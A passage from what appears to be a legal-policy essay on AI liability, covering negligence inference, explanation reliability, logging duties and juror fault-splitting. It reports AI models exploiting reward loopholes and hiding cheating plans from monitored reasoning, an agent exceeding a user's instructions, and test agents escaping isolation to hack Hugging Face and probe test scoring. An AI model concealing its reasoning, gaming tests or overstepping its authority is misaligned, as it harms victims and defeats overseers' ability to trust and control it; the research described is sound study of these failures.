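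Under some versions of the rule, courts consider whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this would do little to distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones, and he proposes two other tests. A model would malfunction under the first if it did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, and under the second if it violated a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would malfunction under both.

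How strongly such an event suggests carelessness depends on how rare it is among careful developers. Suppose one developer in ten is careless. In the running example, careless developers have twice as many accidents as careful ones, so after an accident the chance that the developer was careless is only 18%. If a particular kind of misbehaviour instead occurs in 2% of careless developers' systems and 0.1% of careful ones', the chance that the developer was careless after that misbehaviour is 69%. The doctrine therefore suits harms that known safeguards nearly always prevent, which are the ones Ramakrishnan has in mind. For new kinds of failure, where care makes little difference, the same inference would mostly blame careful developers.

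The doctrine would also let claimants who can't find an expert reach a jury, but they would still have to show that the model's behaviour caused the harm.

### Whether an explanation is true

Discounts for explainability and presumptions against opaque systems depend on a court's ability to recognise a real explanation. A developer can offer two main kinds: a post-hoc explanation, which a separate tool calculates after the event, and the model's own account of its reasoning, which many recent models write out before they answer.

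An interested party can manipulate post-hoc explanations. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation tools use to probe a system. The tools produced explanations that hid the discrimination. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued in 2022 that a developer doesn't need to cheat, because different methods can give different, defensible explanations of the same decision, and a developer facing a lawsuit can choose the one that suits it.

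A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong without anyone manipulating it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

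Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested in 2025 whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. They also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

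Other results are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues reported in 2025 that models sometimes gave the same answer to two opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this for 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it for only 0.04% when allowed to reason at length.

Training can also affect how well a model's stated reasoning explains its actions. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. The model kept cheating but learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning. A developer that trained its model to reason in a responsible tone could therefore end up with records that look good in court but do little to explain why the model acted, even if the developer did not mean to mislead anyone. In September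 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that it had become harder to follow what a model is doing from what it shows.

A court could have an independent expert test an explanation by altering the model's inputs, as good benchmarks do. The expert would need the same version of the model with the same settings, but the developer may have withdrawn that version years before the trial. A duty to keep evidence would therefore have to cover the model as well as its logs.

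### Reconstructing what happened

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that interpretability research isn't yet reliable enough for a trial to depend on, and that courts should rely mainly on the log of what the user and the system did. In one of his cases, a man asked an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A court could see from the log that the agent had exceeded his instructions, without looking inside the model. Yao would decide who should pay by finding where the log departs from the user's instructions.

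The Davos log concerned one user and one agent. It was much harder to reconstruct what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers.

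A victim could hardly have reached these conclusions alone. Hugging Face could look for signs of the break-in on its own computers, but the agents' reasoning and most of the evidence of how they had cooperated came from a test that OpenAI was running. METR must have depended heavily on records that OpenAI held and chose to share. Ramakrishnan lists METR among the testing organisations whose staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's finding about the agents' purpose also rests partly on what the agents wrote, and the research on stated reasoning gives some reason to doubt such statements.

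OpenAI had admitted its part by then, so it wasn't opposing the investigators. Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April. A developer that expected to pay for the whole harm would have more reason to wait for the victim to find the evidence.

### When the record is missing

A developer that keeps no logs can't be made to produce them. Yao would make forensic logging, meaning records good enough to reconstruct an incident, part of an AI developer's duty of care. A claimant could then argue that failing to keep logs was itself negligent. But that failure didn't cause her injury, so the argument fails under the ordinary rules of negligence, and the penalty has to come from the rules of evidence.

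US federal courts have a rule for electronic records that a party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. If the records are lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced, the court may order measures to repair the disadvantage to the other side. To tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, the court must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule doesn't cover logs that never existed, so a developer that decides not to record anything is better off under it than one that deletes its records after an accident.

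The European presumptions described earlier can apply to a developer that never kept logs, if the claimant can't otherwise prove her case. In the running example, a strictly liable developer without logs pays for 40% of the harm it causes. It would be careful if it had to pay for more than half, which would happen if victims used the presumption to win more than one in six of the cases they would otherwise lose. For the developer to also spend $0.3 million on logs that raise the recovery probability to 80%, victims would have to win more than eleven in twelve of those cases. Between those two rates, the developer would be careful but would not keep logs.

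Legislators can also require logs directly. Kierans and colleagues describe the standard for aircraft software, which requires documentation that traces the software throughout its life and that safety authorities can audit. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but the logs generally have to be kept for only six months at a minimum. Under the product liability directive, a victim has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so the logs may be deleted long before she sues.

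Keeping logs for longer reduces users' privacy, because a chatbot's logs are private conversations. In May 2025, a US judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. An independent body could hold logs under seal and release them only after an accident, which would also make it harder for a developer to alter them. Neither arrangement helps when a criminal runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

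### How jurors divide the blame

Explanations of an AI system's decisions may not have much influence on how jurors assign fault. Gabriel Lima and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,153 participants in total, published in 2023, and found that a system's explainability did not affect how much people blamed the system, its designers or its users.

Information about an AI system's mistakes can affect jurors' verdicts. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues reported in 2025, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About half found against the radiologist when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and almost three-quarters did when the system had detected it. That second share fell to about half when jurors were also told how often the system raised false alarms.

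Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide fault when a generative AI system causes harm. They recruited 199 people in the United States through the recruitment website Prolific. Each person judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

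Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed the system more often in the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm. When they could no longer blame the system, they gave part of its share to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgments. Some of these participants had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 of the 95 judgments where the researchers could check for this, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share.

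One participant originally assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Adding the system's share to the company's would have put the company 55% at fault, but the participant later gave it 47%. This difference would change the developer's choice in the running example if the company is the developer and pays a share of the harm equal to its share of the fault, however careful it was. At 55%, being careful costs it $2.1 million and being careless $2.2 million, so it is careful. At 47%, being careful costs $1.94 million and being careless $1.88 million, so it is careless.

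The participants were more consistent in ranking the parties by fault than in dividing fault between them. Nguyen and colleagues asked them whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. When a participant's answers were worse for one party than for another, the participant assigned that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When the answers were the same for both, the two shares of fault were within ten percentage points in only 37% of comparisons. Juries would therefore find it hard to apply rules that need a precise split of the damages.

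In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money. Some were told about rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives a victim nothing if she is at least 50% at fault. Participants who were told about a threshold crossed it in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 for those who weren't. Averaged over the four rules, learning about the threshold made a result in the victim's favour 3.9 percentage points more likely, though the lower end of the margin of error was almost zero. Some of those who crossed the threshold gave reasons unrelated to the money. One raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the threshold, citing an assurance that the case description didn't mention.

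The participants read a paragraph about each case and decided alone, without hearing witnesses or weighing conflicting evidence about testing. The study therefore measures how people divide fault once they know the facts, and can't show whether they would recognise a careful developer. It also treats the deployer and the developer as one party, so it doesn't show how jurors would divide blame between them.

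Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly. Under this rule, a victim can collect everything she is owed from any party at fault, so she would no longer lose money when blame moves from the company to a user who can't pay. The developer would also pay for more of the harm it could have prevented. The rule doesn't help when the blame moves to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments, because the law then reduces what she is owed.
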